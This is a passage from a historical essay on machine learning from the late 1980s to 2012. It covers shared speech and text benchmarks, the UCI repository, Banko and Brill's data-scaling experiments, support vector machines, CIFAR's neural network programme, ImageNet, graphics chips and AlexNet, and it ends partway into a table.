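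Researchers complained that the frequent tests felt like being back in kindergarten. But the computational linguist Kenneth Church, quoted by Hardt and Recht, observed that people who had objected to two tests a year began to evaluate themselves every hour. Liberman adds that the method let new groups join without collecting their own data, and that falling error rates justified steady funding for decades, even before anyone had a successful product. The method thus broke the loop in which weak demonstrations lead to smaller grants and then to weaker demonstrations. Bill Highleyman had offered shared data in the 1960s, but nobody's grant depended on using it.

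### What the money bought

IBM also wanted to share the cost of data. In 1987 Jelinek's group commissioned a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, from the University of Lancaster. Housewives led by a high-school dropout did the work, and Jelinek was willing to accept somewhat lower quality to get more of it. That year he also urged DARPA to build an American collection. He thought a university should hold it, because owners of text would charge a rich company like IBM too much.

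The Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992, hosted by the University of Pennsylvania. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) write in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that it was meant to fix a lack of access to shareable data that was impeding research. Several of them worked for the consortium, so this is its own view of why the field needed it.

*Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) lists the sizes of the main speech collections. To these the table adds an entry from Hardt and Recht for TIMIT, a DARPA-funded dataset first released on CD-ROM in 1988.

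| Collection | Material | Speakers | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI Digits | Read digits | 326 | 4 hours |
| Resource Management | Read queries about ships | 109 | 4 hours |
| TIMIT | Read sentences | 630 | About 5 hours |
| North American Business News | Read news articles | 84, later 284 | 12 hours, later 62 |
| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | 70, later 543 | 2 hours, later 240 |

The business news collection also came with more than 300 million words of text for language models. Even if every three-word sequence in that text had been different, it would have covered only about 0.2% of the sequences possible with IBM's 5,000-word vocabulary.

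For grammar, the standard collection was the Penn Treebank, first released in 1992. Researchers usually trained on about a million words of it, with each word's part of speech and each sentence's structure marked by hand. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, by Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft Research, provides a way to estimate the cost of such work. It supposes that a program guesses parts of speech with 95% accuracy and that a person earning $10 an hour checks every guess. Approving a correct guess takes 5 seconds and fixing a wrong one takes 15, for an average of 5.5 seconds per word. At that rate, a million words would take about 1,500 hours and cost about $15,000.

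The Penn Treebank must have cost considerably more, because people also had to mark the sentence structure, write the manuals and learn the rules. But even a hundred times that sum would be under 5% of the $33 million that DARPA committed to neural networks in 1988. A large sponsor could therefore afford annotation, but few sponsors outside speech and language had chosen to pay for it.

### How fast the errors fell

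Makhoul and Schwartz reported that word error rates in speech recognition had fallen more than fivefold in a decade, or about 15% a year. They mainly credited better mathematical models, but also thought shared recordings and standard tests were important. Part of that decade came before DARPA's first test, so shared recordings and tests can't account for the whole improvement.

Later tests suggest that progress continued at a similar rate. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) reported in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* that the lowest error rate on radio and television news fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998, a drop of about 17%. In a 1995 pilot test on a single business news programme, the best system had misrecognized 27% of words, though the material was different. Liberman attributes the long decline to many small improvements that accumulated without any major breakthrough.

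The 1998 tests also give some idea of how much computing helped. The best systems took roughly 2,000 times as long as the recording to transcribe it. Groups that had to finish within ten times its length had an error rate of 16.1%, almost the same as the previous year's best. Cutting computing 200-fold therefore raised the error rate by about as much as a year of research had lowered it. This comparison covers only the computing used to transcribe speech, because NIST didn't limit how much the groups used in training.

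Telephone conversations were much harder. ISIP, a speech research group, lists results from autumn 1997 in which the lowest error rates were 35.1% on one set of calls and 53.7% on another. The recognizers came from many of the same laboratories and used similar methods. People on the phone interrupt themselves and speak ungrammatically over poor lines, and a few hundred hours of recordings were not enough to overcome these problems.

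The subjects with shared data had made rapid, measurable progress, but they had started from a very low point, and machines were still far behind people. Lippmann found that the best recognizer got 0.72% of digit strings wrong, while attentive listeners got 0.009% wrong. On clearly read speech in general, machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people.

### A graduate student's collection

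Machine learning researchers outside speech got much of their shared data from David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Aha wanted to compare nearest-neighbour methods, which label a new example by finding the most similar old ones, with Quinlan's decision trees. He thought it was "ridiculous" that the field had no common collection, so he gathered data sets and in 1987 made them available for anyone to copy over the network.

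Researchers adopted the UCI repository quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. DARPA's programme also allowed such comparisons, but the repository had no neutral scorer. Its data came with the correct answers, so researchers set aside their own test examples and scored their own results.

Most of the data sets were small tables. The most popular, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, has four measurements for each of 150 iris flowers. If a researcher holds back 50 flowers for testing, one mistake changes the error rate by two percentage points. One of the larger sets, Adult, has 14 facts about each of nearly 50,000 people from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict who earned more than $50,000.

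Aha used the format of Quinlan's programs, in which each example is a row of named attributes. This suited decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, but a photograph or a recording doesn't fit naturally into a short row. Small tables also favoured simple methods. A network like the Bell Laboratories digit reader, which had 2,578 independent numbers to learn, would have had to learn 17 for every flower in Fisher's data. Researchers who judged methods mainly by such tables were unlikely to find out which would improve most with more examples.

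At a major conference in 1995, Lorenza Saitta complained that the repository allowed people to publish dull papers about slight variations on existing algorithms. Yet speech recognition had also advanced through slight improvements. One difference was that DARPA kept setting harder tasks, moving from queries about ships to newspaper articles and then to broadcasts and telephone calls, and it paid for new data each time. Researchers using the repository could keep improving their scores on Fisher's flowers without facing a harder problem.

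### A thousand times more text

Language researchers had a similar problem by 2001. The Penn Treebank was still their standard training data, and the average training set in papers at the Workshop on Very Large Corpora had barely grown between 1995 and 2000. By then, the web contained more than 500 billion words of text, according to some estimates.

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested how much this mattered. They wanted to improve a grammar checker and were considering new algorithms, but decided to try existing ones with more data first. They took words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether", hid each occurrence in a text, and had a program use the surrounding words to choose the right one. Labels cost nothing, because in well-edited text the correct answer is the word the writer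 used.

They assembled a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained each method on the first million words, then the first five million, and so on up to the full billion. They tested each method on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training data, and averaged its accuracy over ten sets of confusable words.

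The main paper compares four methods. Two are the perceptron and winnow, a close relative that multiplies its weights instead of adding to them. Another, naive Bayes, combines the evidence from each nearby word as if the words were independent. The simplest, a memory-based learner, chooses whatever appeared most often in training between the word before the gap and the word after it. If that pair never appeared in training, the learner uses only the preceding word, then only the following word, and finally the most common answer overall.

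Accuracy kept rising up to a billion words, by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in data. In the companion paper, which compared five methods, the worst one trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. The memory-based learner was among the best at a million words but the worst at a billion, while the method that started out worst improved greatly. The memory-based learner may have fallen behind partly because it used only two neighbouring words, whereas the methods that overtook it in the main paper also used words farther away. Even so, a researcher with only a million words would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method to develop.

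Small data sets also hid the benefit of adding more data. When Banko and Brill trained winnow on parts of the older million-word Brown corpus, its accuracy seemed to be levelling off. Combining several methods by vote, another popular improvement, helped with very small training sets, added little beyond a million words, and reduced accuracy on the largest sets.

Next they tested whether unlabelled text could replace labelled text. They trained ten versions of naive Bayes on a million labelled words, used them to label new text, and kept only the cases where all ten gave the same label. The table shows the accuracy after they retrained the program on the enlarged set.

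| Training text | then / than | among / between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million labelled words | 96.24% | 81.83% |
| Plus 100 million words labelled by the program | 97.15% | 82.70% |
| Plus 500 million words labelled by the program | 95.88% | 82.48% |
| 1 billion labelled words | 98.78% | 90.21% |

The extra text helped a little at first, then made the program worse, probably because it kept choosing examples like those it already handled. This method was limited by a shortage of correct answers, which more text alone could not fix. Having people label the examples on which the ten versions disagreed most worked better, especially when half the examples were chosen at random so that hard cases didn't dominate.

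More data also required more computing. One of the five methods in the companion paper could not run on more than 100 million words, and the programs' stored rules and weights took up more space as the data grew. When the researchers examined a sample of the errors winnow still made after training on a billion words, they judged that 57% came from informative words it had not seen in training and 42% from contexts too ambiguous for the information it used. More examples of the same kind would not have fixed the second group.

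### Was data the missing input?

Banko and Brill's experiment is the strongest evidence from this period that data was a bottleneck, because they varied the amount of data and kept the methods fixed. The perceptron, whose learning rule was more than forty years old, was still becoming more accurate at a billion words. But choosing between two or three words is a narrow task, and engineers had already decided which features of the text the program should use, so the result does not show that a 1960s perceptron could have read handwriting with enough examples.

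The wider comparison with speech is less clear, because sponsors provided money, researchers, tests and data together. Speech was also unusually easy to measure. A recording has more or less one correct transcript, and if the speaker reads from a script, producing the transcript takes almost no extra work. Similarly, IBM could start work on statistical translation in 1987 because the Canadian parliament already published its debates in English and French. Nobody had a comparable supply of correct answers for common sense or planning a robot's actions. Sponsors may therefore have paid for data in fields where progress was likely anyway.

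Ideas mattered too. Mathematicians had developed the theory of hidden Markov models in the late 1960s, but many language researchers resisted statistical methods for years. An anonymous reviewer rejected IBM's first translation results in 1988, remarking that "the crude force of computers is not science". In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls being sure in 1984 that Jelinek's approach could not be useful. He gradually changed his mind after about five years, partly because of DARPA's meetings. His case suggests that shared tests helped to correct a mistaken idea as well as supplying data that researchers had lacked.

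The same tests could also narrow research. Lippmann found that recognizers tuned to one collection generally did worse on others. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues still reported in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021) that systems with impressive benchmark scores struggled in other uses. TIMIT's speakers were also a narrow group, since 70% were men, 92% were white, and most worked for Texas Instruments. Banko and Brill partly blamed standard data sets for the small training sets in language research. Training every method on the same million words made comparisons fair, but it didn't show what the methods could do with a hundred million.

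## 1995 to 2008: neural network research on small grants

About 2,000 people came to the neural network conference in San Diego in 1987. By 2012, Mitchell recalls, neural networks were "very scarce" in machine learning, and fairly few researchers still worked on them. Most of the field had moved to statistical methods, including one from the same laboratory as the zip code reader.

### Support vector machines

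Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik of Bell Laboratories published the standard form of the support vector machine in 1995. Suppose a program must sort examples by a single measurement, and it has one "no" example at 2 and one "yes" example at 6. Any cutoff between 2 and 6 sorts both correctly. The perceptron's rule stops at the first cutoff that works, which might be 2.1, and that cutoff would misclassify a new "no" at 2.5. A support vector machine puts the cutoff at 4, as far as possible from both examples. Adding a "no" at 0 or a "yes" at 9 would not move the cutoff, because only the examples nearest to it (the support vectors) determine its position.

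With many measurements, the cutoff becomes a flat surface, and the program looks for the surface with the widest gap on either side. It finds the weights w and the offset b that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr)$$

Here xᵢ is the list of measurements for example i, and yᵢ is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The first term is small when the gap is wide. The second penalizes examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side, and the researcher chooses C to set the weight of this penalty.

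A flat surface can't solve exclusive-or when drawn through the original measurements, but it can when drawn through their products. If "off" is −1 and "on" is 1, the product of the two inputs is −1 when exactly one is on and 1 otherwise, so a cutoff on the product separates the two cases. For a 16 by 16 image, there are about 183 million ways to multiply four pixel values together, counting those that use a pixel more than once. The program doesn't have to list them, because it only needs a measure of how similar two images are. It can account for all these products by multiplying the two images pixel by pixel, adding up the results and raising the total to the fourth power. Researchers call such a shortcut a kernel.

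Training a support vector machine means minimizing a bowl-shaped function, so any procedure that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest value. Two laboratories using the same data, kernel and C should therefore get the same classifier. Training a neural network could produce different classifiers from different random starting weights, and researchers couldn't be sure that a much better solution didn't exist.

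### Why small data sets favoured it

A support vector machine typically has two settings to choose, C and a number that controls the kernel. Trying ten values of each takes 100 training runs. For a neural network, a researcher had to choose the number of layers, the units in each layer, how to connect them, the step size, the starting weights and when to stop training. Trying every combination of just three options for each would take 729 runs.

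Small data sets also made it hard to tell which combination was best. With 500 test examples and an error rate of 5%, chance alone typically shifts the result by about one percentage point, so a redesign that improved accuracy by half a point could easily look like a failure. People with experience of neural networks could choose sensible designs, but newcomers would often get better results from a support vector machine.

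Which method needed more computation also depended on the amount of data. A support vector machine mainly compares examples in pairs, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the comparisons, while for a neural network it only doubles the work of each pass. The table shows how many multiplications it takes to compare every pair of 256-pixel images, and how many it takes to send the images thirty times through a network like the 1989 digit reader.

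| Training examples | Comparing every pair | Thirty passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 billion | 3 billion |
| 5,000 | 3.2 billion | 15 billion |
| 60,000 | 460 billion | 177 billion |
| 1 million | 128,000 billion | 3,000 billion |

On these figures, the network takes less computation than the support vector machine above about 23,000 examples. The estimate leaves out the work of correcting the network's weights and of finding the best surface for the support vector machine, and it assumes the simplest way of running the support vector machine. In 1998 John Platt of Microsoft Research published a training procedure that adjusts the influence of two examples at a time and doesn't have to store every comparison, which made larger problems practical on one desktop computer. But its running time still generally grew faster than the number of examples.

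A researcher with a few thousand examples and one computer therefore had good reasons to prefer support vector machines, but those reasons might not hold with more data and computing power. Banko and Brill had found in 2001 that the best method at a million words could be the worst at a billion. Few groups had enough labelled images to run a similar test.

Support vector machines were one of several alternatives. Mitchell says the main change of the 1990s was that the field took up statistics and probability, which it had mostly ignored. Many researchers adopted Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had developed in the 1980s. Such a network might connect smoking, lung cancer and an abnormal X-ray, with probabilities attached to each connection. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, so describing them without assumptions takes 1,023 probabilities. If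 each fact depends directly on at most two others, 40 are enough. People's knowledge of which facts affect which therefore reduced the number of examples a program needed.

Others combined the votes of many decision trees. Mitchell judged that decision trees were probably among the most widely used commercial methods by 2010. All these methods were useful, so a student in 2000 could choose one of them without being hostile to neural networks.

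### The slump after expert systems

Funding for AI had also fallen. Expert systems had driven the boom of the 1980s, and the usual success story was a program at Digital Equipment that configured computers to customers' requirements. It began with 480 rules, and the company claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. As Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, most companies that bought expert system software then found they had to hire specialists to maintain it, just when a shortage had pushed up specialists' wages. Demand collapsed, and DARPA dropped its flagship project for a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987.

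Haigh calls what followed "a two-decade slump". No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, between 1995 and 2010. By 2010, mentions of artificial intelligence in a large collection of English books had fallen to less than a third of their 1980s peak. His article *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, adds that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and was lowest around 1999. Grants became harder to get, which reduced openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. He found no sign that established professors left AI in large numbers or that universities stopped teaching it.

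Some of the apparent decline was a change of name. Companies kept using rule-based programs but called them business logic. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) cites a 1997 magazine article headed "Just don't call it AI" and says that AI tools had to lose the label before companies would accept them. Machine learning researchers had their own conferences and had often avoided the label, so counts of AI mentions or AI conference visitors would not reliably include them.

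The collapse of expert systems could hurt neural network research even though it had little to do with whether neural networks worked, because both fields depended on the same agencies and university departments. In a survey of more than 700 neural network researchers, published in 1990, those who had entered during the boom were more likely than earlier entrants to cite recent successes, available funding, financial rewards or a lack of other topics as reasons for joining. Earlier entrants put more weight on how intellectually compelling the subject was. People who join a field for its money and successes are presumably the first to leave when both appear elsewhere, so the survey helps to explain why the number of researchers fell so far.

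### The Canadian programme

Geoffrey Hinton had moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in the Reagan administration's missile defence project. He told the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit organization that funds networks of researchers, that he also moved partly because it had offered him a fellowship.

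In 2004 Hinton and his colleagues persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. About 15 people, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, met in a Vancouver hotel to make the case. Mel Silverman, a physician who recommended programmes for funding, liked the group's ambition and persistence. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists 11 early members, including Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng. Hinton led the programme for ten years, and CIFAR renewed it in 2008 and 2014, according to CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*.

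CIFAR reportedly gave the group about $10 million over ten years, an average of $1 million a year, which is plausible given the institute's size. Industry Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research* (2013) reports that a federal grant of $25 million covered about a third of CIFAR's revenue over the five years to 2012, so its total revenue was about $15 million a year. If CIFAR had about as many programmes in those years as the 14 it had by 2017, an equal share would have been a little over $1 million a year for each programme, before administrative costs.

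The programme's budget of $1 million a year came to about $67,000 for each of its 15 members, roughly enough for one postdoctoral researcher or a couple of students. Some of the money also had to pay for travel. Even before allowing for inflation, the budget was less than a twentieth of the $23 million a year that DARPA committed to neural networks in 1988.

Members of CIFAR's programmes kept their jobs at their own universities. In the period covered by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR)* (2017), the institute typically paid for two or three meetings a year for each programme and gave members money for their research. Programmes lasted at least five years before outside experts reviewed them, so members didn't need quick results to keep their support.

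The programme also trained newcomers. Its first summer school, in Toronto in 2005, lasted a week and had 28 participants. CIFAR selected them competitively, which suggests that more than 28 people wanted to learn about the subject.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the money. CIFAR credits the programme with helping to start the later boom, but it has an interest in doing so. The government's evaluators warned that most CIFAR projects had other funders, and that members often produced their results in work that others funded. Hinton's early work in Toronto had support from Canada's national science and engineering council as well as from CIFAR. LeCun and Bengio already held university posts, so they could have continued their research anyway. The programme's more distinctive contribution was probably to bring scattered researchers together regularly, when few of their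 departmental colleagues shared their interests.

### Rejected papers and scarce students

Most accounts of hostility to neural networks come from people who were later proved right. Members of the Canadian group recall that in 2007 the organizers of NIPS, the conference founded for neural network research, turned down their proposal for a workshop on networks with many layers. The group held its own meeting alongside the conference, with CIFAR's help. Mitchell, who didn't belong to the group, says machine learning researchers had "kind of scoffed at neural networks for several decades". His agreement makes the general claim of hostility more credible, though he too was speaking after neural networks had succeeded.

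Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft Research wrote in 2003 that, according to the NIPS organizers, submissions for 2000 with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than average to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" or "Bayesian networks" were more likely. Reviewers may have been prejudiced against neural networks. The remaining neural network papers might also have been weaker, if the strongest students had already moved to newer methods. Comparing acceptance rates for papers of similar quality could separate these explanations.

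There is less evidence about jobs and students. Haigh links scarce grants to fewer job openings across AI, but gives no count for neural networks. At the University of Manchester in 1994, two of the seven members of the AI group worked on neural networks, and students soon studied them in an ordinary second-year course. The new standard textbook of 1995, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had one chapter on them out of 27. Neural networks were therefore a normal minority subject in the mid-1990s, more respectable than in the early 1980s, and the isolation that members of the Canadian group remember came later.

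### Free papers and shared programs

Changes in publishing helped researchers whatever methods they used. In 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned together. They objected that its publisher charged high prices and limited access to papers that researchers had written and reviewed largely without pay. They backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, started the year before, which let authors keep their copyright and put every paper online for free. Readers could now see a paper the day it appeared instead of ordering a printed copy by post.

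Many researchers also put drafts on their own web pages, so others could read about a method months before publication. Physicists had run a central server for such preprints since 1991, but machine learning researchers didn't rely on it heavily until after 2008.

Papers still didn't include the programs behind their results. In 2007 Sören Sonnenburg and 15 co-authors argued in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* that researchers rarely shared their programs because they got little credit for doing so. Anyone who rewrote a method from its description might then fail to reproduce the result because the paper had omitted a detail. Two of the co-authors, LeCun and Léon Bottou, had needed to build their own simulator in the 1980s. The group proposed that journals review software and publish short articles about it, which researchers could list when they applied for jobs. The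 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* opened a section for such articles.

Researchers shared software unevenly before 2007, and support vector machines probably benefited. By 2001 newcomers could download free programs such as SVMlight and LIBSVM and get good results with little expertise. Neural network software existed too, but training a network successfully still took experience with its many settings. A method that was easier to package as software could therefore spread faster than an equally accurate one.

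### More than a handful of people

Neural network researchers were outsiders to the leading AI departments, but a good deal of the work went on elsewhere. The story that a few outsiders kept the research going leaves out that other work. It is popular partly because the outsiders tell it themselves. One participant, quoted in Toronto Life, said, "We were clearly outside the establishment."

Bell Laboratories paid for the longest-running practical project. After field trials, the company NCR put the laboratory's digit recognition into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Patrick Haffner reported in 1998 that the system read several million cheques a day. AT&T and its successor companies thus supported neural networks through much of the slump, while Vapnik was developing the chief rival method in the same research organization. At Carnegie Mellon, the doctoral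 student Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a vehicle from camera images, using a human driver's steering as the correct answer for each image. The network eventually needed about five minutes of driving to learn a road, and it drove most of a hundred-mile trip from Pittsburgh to Erie.

Speech researchers also used neural networks during the 1990s. Nelson Morgan's group in Berkeley, for example, trained them to estimate the sound probabilities inside hidden Markov models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, was also outside the Canadian programme. Haigh repeats the journalist Cade Metz's account of a 2009 summer project at Microsoft, in which Hinton and two students took a few months to match a speech recognizer that the company had been working on for more than a decade. The comparison somewhat overstates what they achieved, since they could use the recordings and tests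 that others had spent that decade assembling.

NIPS never shrank to a handful of people either. About 750 attended in 1987. Attendance tripled between 2010 and 2015 to 3,800, according to a magazine report cited in the literature, which implies nearly 1,300 in 2010. Many attendees worked on other methods, so fewer were neural network researchers. But the attendance means the Canadian group worked within a healthy machine learning community and had access to its data sets, reviewers and students.

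A small number of people continued a more specific research programme, which aimed to train networks with many layers to find useful features on their own. Bell Laboratories had shown that such networks could read digits well enough to be commercially useful. Few people outside Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano were risking their careers on extending them to other tasks.

### Would more money have helped?

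Neural networks remained competitive at recognizing handwriting. In their 1998 paper, LeCun and his colleagues compared methods on 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. When they added distorted copies of the training digits, the best single network and the best support vector machine each misread 0.8% of the test digits, and a combination of networks misread 0.7%. In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt reduced a network's error rate to 0.4% by generating more realistic distortions. They wrote that the most important practice was to get a training set "as large as possible". Distorted copies need computing time but no new labels, so faster machines could partly make up for a shortage of data.

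Networks with many layers had a problem that faster machines would not have fixed. Back-propagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit it passes. For the standard smooth unit, whose output runs from 0 to 1, that slope is at most 0.25. With weights near 1, a signal that travels back through ten layers shrinks to about a millionth of its size, so the last layers learn while the first ones hardly change. Making up for this with longer training would take roughly a million times as many steps. The Bell Laboratories digit readers reduced the problem by using another smooth unit, with outputs on both sides of zero and a slope of up to about 1. But its slope also falls towards zero when its input is large, so the signal could still fade.

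Researchers solved this problem with new methods. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described one for networks that read sequences step by step. It used a unit that carries its stored value forward unchanged, so the error signal can travel back without shrinking. In 2006, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh described another. They first trained each layer separately, without labels, to capture patterns in the layer below, and then adjusted the whole network. The network misread 1.25% of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine that also had no built-in knowledge of which pixels were neighbours. That difference of 15 digits is roughly what chance could produce, so the result was stronger evidence that deep networks could be trained than that they were more accurate than support vector machines.

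A still simpler remedy was to change the unit. Hinton told Mitchell that using rectified linear units was one of his suggestions for the network that won an image recognition contest in 2012. Such a unit outputs zero when its total input is negative and otherwise outputs the total, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active. A programmer could have made that change in one line in 1990, on any computer that could run a neural network. But the change makes little difference in a network with one or two middle layers, and researchers with a few thousand examples had little reason to train a network with ten.

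## 2007 to 2012: ImageNet, graphics chips and tests of which shortage mattered

When Fei-Fei Li became a computer science professor at Princeton in January 2007, collections of labelled photographs were small. One of the standard ones, Caltech 101, had about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories. Li had built it as a doctoral student, checking the pictures herself over a few months. Her programs had worked better with it, and other researchers had adopted it as a benchmark, so she decided to make a far larger collection.

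### Fourteen million labelled images

Li wanted to include every kind of object that people commonly encounter. One vision scientist had estimated that the average person recognizes about 30,000 kinds. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words. After she removed the verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", about 22,000 countable things remained, from ambulance to zucchini. An image search engine would supply candidate pictures for each category, and people would check that the pictures matched it.

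Li planned to hire dozens of Princeton undergraduates to check the images. She and her student Jia Deng streamlined the work as far as they could, but still calculated that it would take more than 18 years. They then learned about Mechanical Turk, a marketplace Amazon had opened a couple of years earlier, where people all over the world do small tasks online for pay. The job took two years with those workers. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the finished collection, ImageNet.

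According to Understanding AI, a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", and colleagues doubted that existing learning methods would benefit from so many pictures. The doubts had some basis. Groups at MIT and New York University had already collected millions of tiny colour images from the web, but researchers who trained networks on them had found it difficult to learn useful features, as Krizhevsky noted in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009).

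The project strained Li's research budget, and she wrote that her laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". Banko and Brill had assumed that checking text would take five seconds per approval and cost $10 an hour. At those rates, 42 million looks would take roughly 58,000 hours and cost roughly $580,000 in labour. The real cost may have been lower, since Mechanical Turk workers were cheaper than students, or higher, since the workers also had to reject unsuitable pictures. That sum would not have strained DARPA's budget, but even DARPA could not have bought the same collection in 1988, because there was no web to take the pictures from.

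Li presented ImageNet at a computer vision conference in 2009, as a poster rather than a talk. To attract attention, she started an annual contest on a subset of 1,000 categories. Eleven teams entered in 2010, and a support vector machine won with results only slightly better than existing work. After the 2011 contest drew fewer entries and another support vector machine barely improved on the first, Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

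### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 units has about 45 million connections, so each example requires about 45 million multiplications. No unit's result depends on another's in the same layer, so in principle a chip could compute them all at once. An ordinary processor does only a few such calculations at a time, because it devotes much of its circuitry to fetching data and controlling which instructions run next. A graphics chip devotes more of its circuitry to arithmetic. It was designed for video games, where different parts of the chip draw different parts of the screen.

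In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used an Nvidia card with 240 small processing cores. Spreading the examples over many ordinary computers would have worked poorly for their networks. The program changes the weights after every small batch of examples, and each change depends on the one before, so the computers would repeatedly have to wait for one another. The graphics chip instead divides the work within each batch.

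But moving data between the computer's main memory and the card was slow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which only 0.5% was arithmetic and the rest was data transfer. So the Stanford group kept all the weights on the card throughout training and loaded the examples in large blocks. The table shows how long one pass through a million examples took for a single layer of connections.

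| Connections | Dual-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

The biggest speed-ups are partly due to the ordinary processor's unusually poor performance on the larger network. From the second row to the third, the number of connections grows ninefold, but the processor's time grows 31-fold. Networks in which each unit saw only a patch of the image ran about 10 times faster on the graphics card, and sparse coding, a different learning method, ran 5 to 15 times faster. Even so, the group could train a network with 100 million weights in about a day instead of several weeks. The comparable published networks they found had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights.

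These networks learned from unlabelled images, using the layer-by-layer training that Hinton's group had introduced in 2006. Raina and colleagues argued that slow training had forced researchers to study small models or use only some of their data. They cited Banko and Brill's finding that simple methods with much more text could beat sophisticated ones. Others had tried graphics chips earlier. In 2006, for example, Patrice Simard and two colleagues used them to run convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights all over the image, as the Bell Laboratories digit reader did.

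Gamers and Nvidia's shareholders, rather than machine learning researchers, paid for the development of these chips. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a system that let programmers use its chips for calculations other than graphics, and it spent billions of dollars on the system. Shareholders were unhappy. The company's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, and downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009. Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009. Nvidia refused his request for a free card, which he made after telling a conference of a thousand researchers to buy them.

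### The 2012 contest

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the third ImageNet contest with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. A program could name five objects for each picture, and its answer counted as an error if the right object was not among them. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The network had eight layers of adjustable weights. In the first five, each unit received input from a small patch of the layer below, and units in different places shared weights. In the last three, each unit received input from the whole layer below, and 1,000 outputs each gave the probability of one category. It had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, a thousand times as many weights as a document reader that LeCun described in 1998. The training set had 1.2 million photographs, which the researchers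 reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. Training went through the set about 90 times and took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with new comments, shows that the network it describes did not win on its own.

| Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Runner-up, averaging several classifiers | 26.2% |
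| One Toronto network | 18.2% |
| Average of five such networks | 16.4% |
| One slightly deeper network, first trained on all of ImageNet | 16.6% |
| Average of seven networks, two of them first trained on all of ImageNet | 15.3% |

The five ordinary networks alone would have taken about four weeks on one pair of cards. The fourth row also gives a rough idea of how much extra data helped. Training first on about twelve times as many images (15 million, in all 22,000 categories) reduced the error rate by 1.6 points, though part of that may have come from the extra layer. Averaging five networks took five times the computing and reduced the error rate by 1.8 points. Once the group had a million labelled images and two graphics cards, more data or computing improved the result only modestly.

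The runner-up helps separate the effect of data from other causes, because that team had the same 1.2 million labelled photographs. It trained classifiers on hand-designed descriptions of small image regions. On the 2010 test images, that year's contest winner had an error rate of 28.2%, the best method published since then had 25.7%, and the Toronto network had 17.0%. By 2012, ImageNet had been available for three years and researchers using the established methods had made little progress with it, so more data was not enough by itself.

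Faster chips alone weren't enough either. Before the contest, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had used graphics chips to train convolutional networks on only 60,000 images of handwritten digits, reducing the error rate to below 0.3%, close to human performance. But photographs of objects vary far more than digits do, and labelled collections before ImageNet had only tens of thousands of them. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that on Caltech 101, the main worry was that a network would memorize the training pictures. Large gains on photographs came only when someone combined a big network, a fast chip and ImageNet, as the scarcest-input model would predict.

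### What was new in the winning network

The basic design was more than twenty years old. The Toronto group combined it with several newer techniques and measured what some of them contributed.

| Ingredient | Date | What the group found |
|---|---|---|
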